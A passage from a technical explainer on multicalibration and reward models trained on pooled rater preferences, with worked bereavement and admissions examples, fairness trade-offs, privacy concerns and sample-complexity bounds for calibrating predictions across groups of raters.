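| R at 0.63 | R only | 0.2 | 0.63 → 0.5 | 0.0311 |
| R at 0.433 | Both | 0.1 | 0.433 → 0.1 | 0.0200 |
| O at 0.433 | O only | 0.2 | 0.433 → 0.6 | 0.0145 |
| Everyone at 0.63 | Neither | 0.5 | 0.63 → 0.8 | 0 |

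The first row of corrections agrees with the formula. The slice has a mass of 0.3 and a gap of 0.197, and 0.3 × 0.197² = 0.0116, which is the difference between 0.0461 and 0.0345. Under the limits above, the algorithm could have made at most 46 corrections from this starting point, and it needed five.

The model ends up right about older religious raters, even though that group wasn't on the list. After the first correction, only older raters had a prediction of 0.433, so the religious raters at 0.433 were exactly the older religious raters. For them, the secular answer went from leading by 0.53 points to trailing by 2.2 in the reward model's scores.

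Each correction reduces the squared error across all raters, but it can increase the error for an individual cell. For example, the prediction for raters who are older but not religious was only 0.03 too high at the start. The first correction made it 0.167 too low, and the fourth fixed it.

### What a merely multiaccurate model misses

A simpler model would make one adjustment for being older and another for being religious, and add the two for people who are both. Fitting it by least squares makes its average prediction correct across the whole population, within O and within R, so it is multiaccurate. A developer would end up with the same model by repeatedly shifting the predictions for everyone, for O and for R in turn to correct each group's average.

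| Raters | True share | Additive model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| O only | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| R only | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.09 |

The model's prediction for older religious raters is off by 0.09 because the effects of age and religiosity don't add. Compared with raters who are neither older nor religious, being older lowers the share who prefer the secular answer by 0.2 and being religious lowers it by 0.3, but being both lowers it by 0.7. Within O, the prediction is too low for one cell and too high for the other, so the errors cancel in the group's average. A calibration check still detects them because the two cells receive different predictions.

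Still, the additive model removes 96% of the pooled model's excess squared error, leaving 0.0018. A multicalibration algorithm with a tolerance of 0.1 would leave the additive model unchanged. Multicalibration's extra protection matters most when people in an intersection differ sharply from what you would expect based on each attribute separately.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found a similar pattern in simulated data with two attributes, labelled gender and ethnicity. A random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but was more biased for some groups. The linear model received the two attributes as inputs, which forced its errors to average zero for each attribute in the training data. When Ye and Li withheld the attributes, the linear model's group biases grew. Choosing the model with the best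 overall accuracy therefore does not reliably give accurate group averages.

### Does multicalibration make a model less accurate?

In principle, correcting a model to make it multicalibrated does not reduce its accuracy, because each correction lowers squared error. A developer can therefore start with the most accurate model available and correct it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the result can be worse than the best model in a chosen collection by at most six times the tolerance, an allowance for rounding and approximation. They also show that if the corrections change a model's predictions a lot, the model becomes substantially more accurate.

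This is very different from requiring equal accuracy for every group, which could mean lowering accuracy for some. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a ten-day weather forecast for two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but A's mayor could complain that it is far more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's. Treating the two cities' sunny days equally would require a worse forecast, since nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

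The argument assumes the algorithm knows each slice's true average. In practice, it must estimate these averages from a limited number of comparisons, so a gap may be due to chance. The risk is greater than in an ordinary statistical test because earlier corrections determine which slices the algorithm checks later. Using the same data to choose slices and to measure them can produce corrections that fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by having the algorithm submit a guess for each slice. It receives the estimated average, with random noise added, only if the guess is far off, a technique from research on data privacy.

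Ye and Li choose corrections on separate validation data and stop early. In their simulations, continuing to correct the model created a trade-off between group calibration and overall error, which the theory for unlimited data would not predict. The claim that multicalibration does not increase overall error is therefore safest when every slice has plenty of data.

### When there are too many groups to list

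The basic algorithm checks every group, which is easy when there are three. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by the values of four attributes. A computer could still check these one by one, but for larger collections, developers need a way to find, without checking every group, one for which the model is miscalibrated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn the search for a group with biased predictions into a learning problem. They take all the cases in one band of predictions and label each with its error, the prediction minus the outcome. If the model is biased for some group in this band, membership in the group correlates with the labels. Finding the group is then like training a second model to predict the first model's errors.

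The second model only needs to be a weak agnostic learner, meaning that whenever a listed group correlates strongly enough with the labels, the model finds some pattern that also correlates with them. That pattern doesn't have to match the worst group, or any listed group. Shifting predictions slightly against it also lowers the squared error, so the stopping argument still applies.

No method can avoid this learning problem entirely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the reverse connection, that anyone with a fast algorithm for multicalibration could use it as a weak agnostic learner. Such learning is computationally hard for some kinds of group. Kanade gives the example of groups separated by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Finding the line that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

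Practical methods use learners that usually work but offer no such guarantee. Ye and Li describe a general version called multicalibration boosting. In each round, an auditor, such as a regression or a set of decision trees, searches for patterns in the current model's errors. The algorithm selects the pattern with the largest violation on the validation data and adjusts the predictions slightly to reduce that violation. It stops when the largest violation is below the tolerance.

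The auditor determines which groups are protected. Ye and Li prove that, under suitable conditions, boosting converges to the best predictor obtainable by adding the auditor's possible corrections to the starting model. An auditor that can only shift whole groups would lead to the additive model above. Decision trees can split older raters by religion, so they can find the intersection. If an auditor finds nothing, the model may be multicalibrated, or the auditor may be unable to identify the groups the model is wrong about.

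Okoroafor studies an idealised auditor, called an oracle, that takes a set of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group that best separates the positive cases from the negative ones. Okoroafor's algorithm can produce a multicalibrated model with a manageable number of calls to this oracle, even if there are infinitely many groups.

Checking somebody else's model for multicalibration can be harder than training a multicalibrated one. Measuring the error requires finding one group whose errors are large when added up over all predicted values. The model may overestimate at some values and underestimate at others, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which. With *m* predicted values there are 2^*m* possible patterns of over- and underestimation, so Okoroafor's method for estimating the error takes 1,024 oracle calls for 10 values and over a million for 20. Okoroafor proves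 that for some collections of groups, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the error closely, under a standard assumption in computer science.

A regulator could avoid this problem by checking for swap multicalibration, a stricter standard that allows the worst group to differ at each predicted value. Because the auditor can treat each value separately, this takes only 40 calls for 20 values. A model that passes the stricter check also satisfies ordinary multicalibration, but a model that fails might too. The stricter check is unnecessary if the list is short enough to check directly.

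### From probabilities to decisions

People often use a model's predictions to make decisions, and their priorities may differ from those of whoever trained the model. A loss function describes these priorities by assigning a penalty to each combination of decision and outcome.

Suppose one developer thinks that giving the secular answer to someone who wants the religious one is as bad as the opposite mistake. That developer should give the secular answer whenever its probability of being preferred is above 0.5. Another developer thinks the first mistake is three times as bad, and should require a probability above 0.75. With the corrected predictions, raters who are older but not religious would get the secular answer from the first developer and the religious answer from the second. Raters who are neither would get the secular answer from both. Neither developer has to retrain the model.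 With the pooled prediction of 0.63, the first developer would give everyone the secular answer and the second would give everyone the religious one.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) showed that multicalibration makes this approach work for a wide range of priorities. An omnipredictor is a single model whose predictions anyone can convert into decisions for their own loss function without looking at the data again. These decisions must be nearly as good as those of the best rule in a comparison class, even if that rule was chosen specifically for that loss function.

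The proof compares a multicalibrated model with any rule in the class. Among cases where the model predicts *v*, multicalibration with respect to the rule means that the rule's decisions are uncorrelated with the outcomes. The rule's average decision is therefore the same for raters who preferred response 1 as for those who preferred response 2. If the loss function is convex, replacing the rule's varied decisions with their average never increases the expected loss. So one fixed decision for all these cases does at least as well as the rule, and the best fixed decision depends only on *v*.

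Gopalan and colleagues extend the result to groups. If the model is multicalibrated for every combination of a group and a rule, its predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions within each group, even if the groups need different loss functions. This would suit a developer who considered a certain mistake worse for some users than for others.

Multicalibration guarantees only that decisions will be as good as those of the comparison class, which may be poor. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can fail for non-convex loss functions and for rules slightly more complex than those in the class, such as rules that apply a cut-off to a group function.

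*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers non-convex losses and requires only multiaccuracy and overall calibration. This is consistent with the earlier limit, even though the condition looks weaker, because the model must be multiaccurate for a different collection of functions. Noarov and Roth explain that these functions are constructed from the loss functions and the comparison rules together, and can form a much richer collection than the original groups.

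Omniprediction is therefore a separate goal from multicalibration, and in some settings an easier one. A developer who only wants good decisions for a known set of loss functions may not need full multicalibration. Full multicalibration is more useful when the probabilities themselves must be right within each group, for example when the developer wants to know how strongly a minority of raters disagrees.

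### Coarse lists and unlisted groups

Multicalibration promises nothing about groups that aren't on the list. If the list contains only everyone, the pooled prediction of 0.63 satisfies it perfectly. Adding O and R was enough to reveal the older religious raters in the worked example, but only because the averages for O and R differed from 0.63. Different numbers, with the same group masses, would have hidden them:

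| Raters | Group mass | Prefer the secular answer | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 52.4% | 63% |
| O only | 0.2 | 89.5% | 63% |
| R only | 0.2 | 89.5% | 63% |
| Both | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| All of O | 0.3 | 63% | 63% |
| All of R | 0.3 | 63% | 63% |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 63% | 63% |

Here the pooled model is perfectly multicalibrated for all three groups (everyone, O and R), so the algorithm would make no corrections. Yet the prediction is wrong for every cell, and is off by 0.53 for the older religious raters. Listing their intersection as a separate group would expose the error. A developer who cares about particular combinations of attributes should list them rather than rely on the algorithm to find them through larger groups.

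Multicalibration also takes the raters' choices as given, including any prejudice they share. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed it to prevent discrimination that arises when an algorithm learns from data, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address unfairness in the data itself.

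## Can one model be right about groups that disagree?

A rater-blind model cannot be right about both groups when they judge the same comparison differently, because it must make the same prediction for both. A rater-aware model can, because it can predict an 80% chance that a rater from one group will prefer the first response and a 10% chance for a rater from the other. But even a model with correct probabilities can be more accurate for one group than for another, and those probabilities do not determine which response a chatbot should give.

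### One prediction for everyone

Suppose two groups judge the same comparison, and the shares who prefer response 1 are *p* and *q*. If a rater-blind model predicts *v*, it is off by |*v* − *p*| for one group and |*v* − *q*| for the other. These errors add up to at least the distance between *p* and *q*, so the larger error is at least

|*p* − *q*| / 2

In the bereavement example, 80% of the raters who are neither older nor religious prefer the secular answer, compared with 10% of the older religious raters. The best compromise is to predict 0.45, which is off by 0.35 for both groups. Neither more training data nor a better algorithm would help.

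Pooled training predicts 0.63, the average over all raters, so it does not produce this compromise. Changing the prediction to 0.45 would help the older religious raters but make the model miscalibrated for raters as a whole.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, calculate how much accuracy a model loses by not knowing the group. With unlimited data, its squared error rises by the variance of the true rates between groups, averaged over cases. For the bereavement comparison, the increase is 0.046, the same excess error that the correction algorithm started with in the previous section.

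The loss is small if the groups mostly agree, or if other inputs reveal who belongs to which group. When Liu and colleagues predicted which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year, leaving out the group attribute made the predictions only slightly less calibrated for each group. But their model still had information about each person, such as education and working hours. A rater-blind reward model has only the text, which reveals little about the rater if somebody else wrote the prompt.

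### Errors that cancel across topics

The limit above applies to a single comparison. Calibration is easier to satisfy, because it averages over all comparisons that receive the same prediction. A group's disagreement on one topic can therefore cancel its disagreement on another.

Suppose 30% of raters are religious and every rater judges two comparisons. In the first, which is about bereavement, response 1 is the secular answer. In the second, a couple wants a reading for their wedding, and response 1 is a passage of scripture while response 2 is a poem.

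| Comparison | Religious raters who prefer response 1 | Other raters who prefer response 1 | Everyone | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 25% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Wedding | 95% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The pooled model is perfectly calibrated for religious raters, for other raters and for each topic, so its multicalibration error is zero if these are the only groups listed. But for religious raters, its prediction is 0.35 too high on bereavement and 0.35 too low on the wedding.

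In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same pattern in yes-or-no decisions. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women can accept half of each race and half of each gender while rejecting every black woman. They found similar problems when applying standard methods to real data.

Whether the errors cancel can also depend on which response the developer labels response 1. If it were always the religious one, the model would predict 40% for bereavement and 60% for the wedding, while 75% and 95% of religious raters preferred it. A calibration check would examine the two predictions separately and find both errors.

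A more dependable approach is to list groups that combine rater attributes with topics, such as religious raters judging prompts about bereavement. This exposes the errors, but a model that can't see who the rater is still can't remove them. On bereavement, 25% of one group and 75% of the other prefer the secular answer. The model makes the same prediction for both groups, so it must be off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

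However, the list cannot include every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. A developer can reasonably demand calibration only for groups that someone could describe without looking at the model's mistakes.

### What a rater-aware model can do

For each comparison, the ideal rater-aware model predicts the true share of raters with each combination of attributes who prefer response 1. In the example above, it would predict 25% and 95% for religious raters, and 75% and 45% for the others.

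This model is calibrated for every group that those attributes and the text can define, however much the groups overlap or disagree. Within any such group, every member who receives a prediction *v* belongs to a cell whose true share is *v*, so the average share among those members is also *v*. Liu and colleagues prove this for a single attribute, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the true probabilities are multicalibrated for any collection of groups.

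Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), tested whether reward models can reverse a prediction when given more information. They built over 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on a stated context, such as whether the user wants nutritional facts or economic analysis in an essay about pineapple on pizza. A seven-billion-parameter reward model picked the right response 51% of the time without the context and 87% with it. A version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. But they generated the data with GPT-4 Turbo and designed it so that the right choice would be easy once the context was known, whereas a rater's age or religion will usually be a much weaker guide to which response the rater prefers.

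Evidence on demographic attributes is mixed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave a model separate layers for groups defined by one attribute, such as age, and found no improvement. In the newer paper, combinations of attributes explained a substantial part of the variation between raters. This fits the four-cell example, where being both older and religious has a larger effect than the two attributes' separate effects added together.

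Li, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that even perfect predictions for every cell recover only part of the information that pooling loses, because people with the same group labels can still hold different views. Suppose every rater in the four-cell example has a fixed preference, so that a model with complete knowledge would have an average training penalty of zero. The pooled model's average penalty is 0.66. Knowing age and religiosity reduces it to 0.56, which recovers only 16% of the lost information.

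### Privacy and stereotyping

A rater-aware model needs the raters' attributes during training and the user's attributes when predicting what that user would prefer. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely contain detailed demographics. When the model is in use, the developer must ask users for their attributes, infer them or do without them.

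The privacy objection arises because such inference is often possible. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can infer sensitive attributes from what people write, and that existing protections, such as removing personal details from the data, do not fully address the risk. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) adds that a system could infer someone's politics and reuse the inference without their consent. The system's behaviour could also reveal the inference to others. For example, if a chatbot answers a grieving user with a prayer, anyone looking at the screen may learn the user's religion.

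Another objection is that a rater-aware model may treat people as stereotypes, even if it is calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated for a group by giving every member the group's average, which hurts members who differ from it. One in ten older religious raters prefers the secular answer, but an ideal model given only age and religion would still predict a 10% chance that this person prefers it.

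*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving language models a person's demographic profile raised average alignment accuracy for five of the seven models tested, by up to 0.27, but only by pushing their responses toward a demographic prototype. More information did not necessarily reduce this effect. In a preliminary test with GPT-5.1, adding values taken from survey data raised the paper's measure of homogenisation from 81.4% to 93.3%.

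*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that demographic prompts helped the groups its language-model judges already favoured and harmed the rest. The evidence comes from three English tasks in one dataset. Both papers studied models given a demographic description, not reward models trained on comparisons labelled with raters' attributes. Multicalibration could detect harm to a listed group in such a reward model, because it checks predictions against the group's actual choices, but it would not detect that the model had failed to account for differences between the group's members.

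A developer could rely less on demographics by using a person's own past choices. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile. This may reduce stereotyping, but it requires keeping a record of each person's preferences.

### Why calibration does not bring equal accuracy

Even with perfect calibration, the ideal rater-aware model is right for 80%, 60%, 50% and 90% of raters in the four cells, as the first section showed.

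In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration generally conflicts with a form of equal accuracy. They were responding to a dispute about software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics objected that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants, while later analyses found its probabilities equally well calibrated for both groups.

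Applied to comparisons, the theorem concerns three conditions:

- The model is calibrated within each group.
- Among raters who chose response 1, the average prediction is the same in every group.
- Among raters who chose response 2, the average prediction is also the same in every group.

A model can meet all three only if it can predict every choice with certainty, or if every group prefers response 1 at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three only when one of these exceptions nearly holds.

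The proof is short. Let μ be the share of a group that chose response 1. Let *y* be the average prediction for those raters and *x* the average for the rest of the group. Calibration makes the group's overall average prediction equal to μ, so

(1 − μ)*x* + μ*y* = μ

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for every group. If two groups have different values of μ, this gives two equations, and their only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. That means the model predicted every choice with certainty.

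The ideal model in the four-cell example shows the conflict:

| Raters | Chose the secular answer | Average prediction for those who chose it | Average prediction for those who chose the religious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 37% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Not religious | 74% | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The model's average prediction was 0.46 for religious raters who chose the secular answer and 0.75 for non-religious raters who made the same choice. Both sets of predictions are calibrated. More data would not close the gap. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, calibration improved as the training set grew, but this kind of imbalance did not shrink.

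The order of the two responses in preference data is arbitrary. If the developer randomises it, every group chooses response 1 half the time, so the equal-rates exception applies. Even then, the ideal model gives the response people preferred an average probability of 0.68, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.82 in the four cells. As with accuracy, the only way to make the cells equal is to lower them all to 0.50, which makes the predictions useless.

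### What pooled training ranks highest

When raters disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled choices ranks responses by how often raters prefer them to a random alternative. This is the Borda count result mentioned earlier, and it is the main theorem of *Distributional Preference Learning*. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model doesn't receive, including who the rater is.

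The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the penalty is as small as possible, every response *y* satisfies

average over alternatives *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Borda score of *y*

If the left side were smaller than the right, raising *r*(*y*) would reduce the penalty, and if it were larger, lowering *r*(*y*) would reduce it. The left side increases with *r*(*y*), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

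This equation resembles multiaccuracy. For each response, the predictions are right on average over its alternatives, but they may be wrong for every pair. Suppose there are three answers to the bereaved user: secular, religious and a blend of the two. Of all raters, 55% rank them secular, blended, religious, and the other 45% rank them blended, religious, secular. If every pair appears equally often, pooled training gives these predictions:

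| Comparison | Raters who prefer the one named first | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Secular or blended | 55% | 37% |
| Secular or religious | 55% | 73% |
| Blended or religious | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by 0.18, even with unlimited data. This happens because, when no set of scores fits the true shares, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

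An algorithm could correct these three probabilities directly, but one score per response could not produce the corrected values. The secular answer beats the blended and religious answers by the same margin, so those two would need equal scores, yet everyone prefers the blended answer to the religious one. A rater-aware model can have the same problem if raters with identical attributes still disagree. A multicalibrated predictor of comparisons is therefore not always a reward model in the usual sense.

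The blended answer has the highest Borda score, 72.5%, compared with 55% for the secular answer, so the pooled model ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, training would instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. The secular answer wins both of its contests, so it would rank first.

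### Borda count and average benefit

A response with a high Borda score does not necessarily benefit people most on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, American financial aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have higher incomes and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% need it badly. The benefits here are hypothetical:

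| Students | Share | Benefit if the chatbot omits the grant | Benefit if it mentions the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 6 | 5 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 6 |

Mentioning the grant is more beneficial on average, but 80% of students prefer the response that omits it. With only these two responses, the Borda winner is the one the majority prefers, so the pooled reward model scores the response without the grant 1.4 points higher.

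The two rules differ because a comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much. The lower-income students gain nine points from the information and the others lose only one, but each student contributes one vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. The rankings agree in some cases, such as when individual differences act like the same kind of random noise on every response.

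Collecting several comparisons from each rater may help. Halpern and colleagues describe simple models in which two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank language models by average benefit.

Average benefit may not be the right goal, though. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, who would have the most influence on the average.

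### Predicting preferences and choosing a response

A rater-aware model that knew each student's income could predict these preferences perfectly. If the chatbot can vary its answer by student, it can give each student the one they prefer. But if it must give everyone the same answer, the developer has to decide how to weigh a small loss for many students against a large gain for a few. The predicted shares don't include the sizes of these losses and gains.

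Pitis and colleagues argue that separating the contexts lets a developer choose how to combine them, whether by Borda count, average benefit or a jury. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual raters would judge a response and the developer decides how many jurors come from each group.

In the four-cell bereavement example, a jury that mirrors the population would give the secular answer 63% of its votes. A jury with equal numbers from each cell would give it 50%, and a jury of only religious raters, in their usual proportions, would give it 37%. All three juries rely on the same correct predictions, so a better reward model would not settle which jury to use. MaxMin-RLHF, another way to choose, favours the worst-served group.

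## How many comparisons does the guarantee need?

A rater-aware model can be right about groups that disagree, but only if the developer collects enough comparisons to learn what each group prefers. The number of comparisons needed to reach a multicalibration error of *e*, called the sample complexity, is about 1/*e*² for a few fixed groups and can be as high as 1/*e*³ for longer lists of groups. If *e* is 0.005, these formulas give 40,000 and 8 million comparisons. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they only show roughly how fast the number grows as *e* shrinks.

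The 1/*e*² comes from estimating a single average. If *n* randomly chosen raters judge the bereavement comparison, the share who pick the secular answer will typically be within about 0.5/√*n* of the true share, so halving the error takes four times as many raters. A 95% margin of error of 0.05 takes about 400 raters, which matches 1/0.05². With no groups to protect, calibration needs no more data than this, because a model that always predicts the overall average is calibrated.

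### From 1/*e*⁷ to 1/*e*³

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier results to the mass-weighted error defined above, so that they can be compared:

| Result | Comparisons | If *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2018) | 1/*e*⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| Algorithms from 2022 and 2023 | 1/*e*⁴ | 160,000 |
| Best possible algorithm (2026) | 1/*e*³ | 8,000 |
| Overall calibration, no groups | 1/*e*² | 400 |

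The conversion puts the 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues at a disadvantage, because they designed it for a different error measure. The tolerance contributes 5.5 to the exponent of 7, and the mass of the smallest group the algorithm covers contributes the other 1.5. A group with a mass below *e* can't have a weighted error above *e*, so the conversion sets the smallest mass to *e*. If the developer fixes a minimum mass instead, the number of comparisons needed scales as 1/*e*^5.5.

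The 1/*e*⁴ algorithms need that many comparisons because they estimate the error at each value a model can output. Suppose there are *m* evenly spaced values. Rounding to the nearest one adds an error of up to about 1/*m*, so keeping the rounding error near *e* takes about 1/*e* values. The errors at these values add up, so each can be only about *e*². Estimating each error that precisely takes 1/(*e*²)² = 1/*e*⁴ comparisons.

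This calculation is too cautious, because it allows for the largest possible error at every value at once. If *n* comparisons are spread evenly over *m* values, each value has *n*/*m* of them, and its average is off by about √(*m*/*n*). The weighted sum of these errors is then also about √(*m*/*n*). Setting this equal to *e*, with *m* = 1/*e*, gives *n* = 1/*e*³, which is 1/*e*² comparisons for each of the 1/*e* values.

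The paper reaches this rate by adapting an algorithm for online multicalibration, where cases arrive one at a time. The algorithm goes through the comparisons in order and revises its prediction rule after each one. The finished model picks one of these rules at random for each prediction.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The same paper proves that some problems require about 1/*e*³ comparisons, whatever algorithm the developer uses. The proof uses a hard case with *m* contexts, such as topics, ordered so that the share of raters who prefer response 1 never falls from one context to the next. At every second context, the share either stays the same or rises slightly, and the learner doesn't know which.

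With 16 contexts and shares starting at 25%, the construction can produce hidden rises of 0.4 percentage points each. Just reducing the standard error to that size takes about 12,000 comparisons per context. Doubling the number of contexts halves the rise, so each context needs four times as many comparisons. With twice as many contexts, the total increases eightfold, so the number of comparisons needed to find all the hidden rises grows as *m*³, where *m* is the number of contexts.

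A model that predicted the overall average could ignore the staircase and still be calibrated for everyone together, but the groups rule this out. Because the staircase never goes down, any value *v* that the model predicts is too high for contexts before a certain point and too low for contexts after it. If the list contained every initial stretch of the staircase, a calibration check could separate the two kinds of error so that they don't cancel.

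Listing every stretch would take *m* groups, but the paper describes a much smaller collection that works almost as well. Its size grows as a power of log *m*, and weighted combinations of its groups approximate every stretch. Any model with a small multicalibration error on these groups must therefore be close to the true shares on average. If it is close enough, its predictions reveal the hidden rises, so training it takes at least as many comparisons as finding the rises. That number is about 1/*e*³ when *m* is close to 1/*e*.

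This is a worst case, with groups and probabilities chosen to be difficult. No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed on all data with fewer comparisons, but real preference data may not require so many.

### A few fixed groups

The proof requires the list of groups to grow, slowly, as the target error shrinks. A fixed number of groups, *k*, divides the population into at most 2^*k* cells, and the developer can estimate each cell's average separately with about 2^*k*/*e*² comparisons in total. For *e* = 0.005, ignoring constants, this is fewer than 1/*e*³ comparisons for up to seven groups.

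Predicting only cell averages would make a poor reward model, though, because it ignores the text. If the developer randomises which response is response 1, raters in every cell defined by rater attributes will prefer response 1 50% of the time on average. A model that always predicts 0.5 would then be perfectly multicalibrated for those groups but useless for telling which response is better.

To keep what an existing reward model has learned about the text, the developer can sort its predictions into bands and estimate the average for each band in each cell. With 20 bands and the four cells from the bereavement example, the developer must estimate 80 averages instead of four, which takes up to 20 times as many comparisons. For *e* = 0.005, the total is around 800,000, a tenth of the worst case for longer lists.

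### Why thousands of groups cost little more

For longer lists, the number of groups affects the cost only through its logarithm, because one comparison provides evidence about every group it belongs to. Suppose a developer measures, for each group, the share of all comparisons in which a member picked response 1. With *n* comparisons, the chance that one of these figures is wrong by more than *t* is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²). With *N* groups, the chance that any figure is wrong by more than *t* is at most *N* times as large. Keeping it below 5% takes

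*n* = ln(40*N*) / (2*t*²)

For *t* = 0.01, this is about 24,000 comparisons for three groups and about 75,000 for the 77,520 groups that can be defined by setting the values of four out of 20 yes-or-no attributes. Having over 25,000 times as many groups only about triples the number of comparisons needed.

The effect on training is smaller still. Noarov and Roth give a bound of

(1/*e* + log *N*) / *e*²

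For *e* = 0.005, 1/*e* is 200, while the logarithm of 77,520 is only about 11.

### Random and fixed predictions

The algorithm that first achieved 1/*e*³ randomizes its predictions, so it could give different probabilities for the same comparison at different times. Noarov and Roth object that this complicates audits and is hard to reconcile with the idea of a trustworthy model. Drawing each prediction once and reusing it doesn't always solve the problem.

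Suppose there are only two comparisons, equally common. Every rater prefers response 1 in comparison A, and no rater does in comparison B. For A, the model predicts 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise predicts 1/3. For B, it predicts 2/3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise predicts 1/3. The comparison is A two-thirds of the time when the model predicts 2/3, and one-third of the time when it predicts 1/3, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if it must give each comparison a fixed prediction of 1/3 or 2/3, its calibration error is at least 1/6.

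This happens because each comparison is so common that one random draw affects half of all cases. For common cases, Noarov and Roth's algorithm estimates the true share directly and allows only predictions near that estimate. The allowed range narrows as a case appears more often in the data, so drawing a prediction once and keeping it does little harm. Fixed predictions made this way need about 1/*e*³ comparisons, down from about 1/*e*⁶ for earlier methods. Preference data may be easy to handle anyway, since most comparisons of free-form text probably occur only once.

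### Training and checking without a list

Okoroafor shows that an algorithm using the oracle described earlier needs about *d*/*e*³ comparisons when a collection has too many groups to list. Here *d* is the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. A list of *N* groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*, so the 77,520 groups have a dimension of at most 16.

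An algorithm that can go through all the groups needs about 1/*e*³ + *d*/*e*² comparisons. For *e* = 0.005 and *d* = 16, this is 8.6 million, compared with 128 million for Okoroafor's method. When *d* is at least about 1/*e*, Okoroafor proves that any algorithm that reaches the groups only through a reasonable number of oracle calls needs the extra comparisons. For smaller *d*, a method that needs fewer comparisons might exist.

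Computation could be a bigger obstacle. The method makes about *d*/*e*⁶ oracle calls, and each call requires training a model to find a group. Even with *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 16, that means training about 16 million models.

Checking a finished model takes fewer comparisons than training one, but it can take more computation. For a model with *m* predicted values, Okoroafor's bounds are:

| Measurement | Comparisons | If *e* = 0.005, *d* = 16, *m* = 20 | Oracle calls if *m* = 20 |
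|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration error | (*d* + *m*) / *e*² | 1.4 million | Over a million |
| Swap multicalibration error | *md* / *e*² | 12.8 million | 40 |
| Rough multicalibration error | *d* / *e*² | 640,000 | Fewer than 80 |

The rough measurement could be wrong by a factor of √*m*, or about 4.5 here. A regulator therefore has to choose between a precise measurement that needs too much computation, a stricter test that needs nine times as many comparisons, and the rough measurement.

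Training a good model can be easier than checking one because the developer can aim for the stricter swap standard, which also keeps ordinary multicalibration error small without the developer having to measure it. But a regulator has to assess whatever model the developer supplies.

### A weaker guarantee and a stronger one

Developers could use fewer comparisons by accepting a weaker guarantee. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study models that are calibrated overall and right on average in each group, but not necessarily calibrated within each group. They prove that this guarantee takes about 1/*e*^2.5 comparisons with random predictions and 1/*e*^2.67 with fixed ones. For *e* = 0.005, that is roughly 570,000 or 1.4 million, compared with 8 million for multicalibration.

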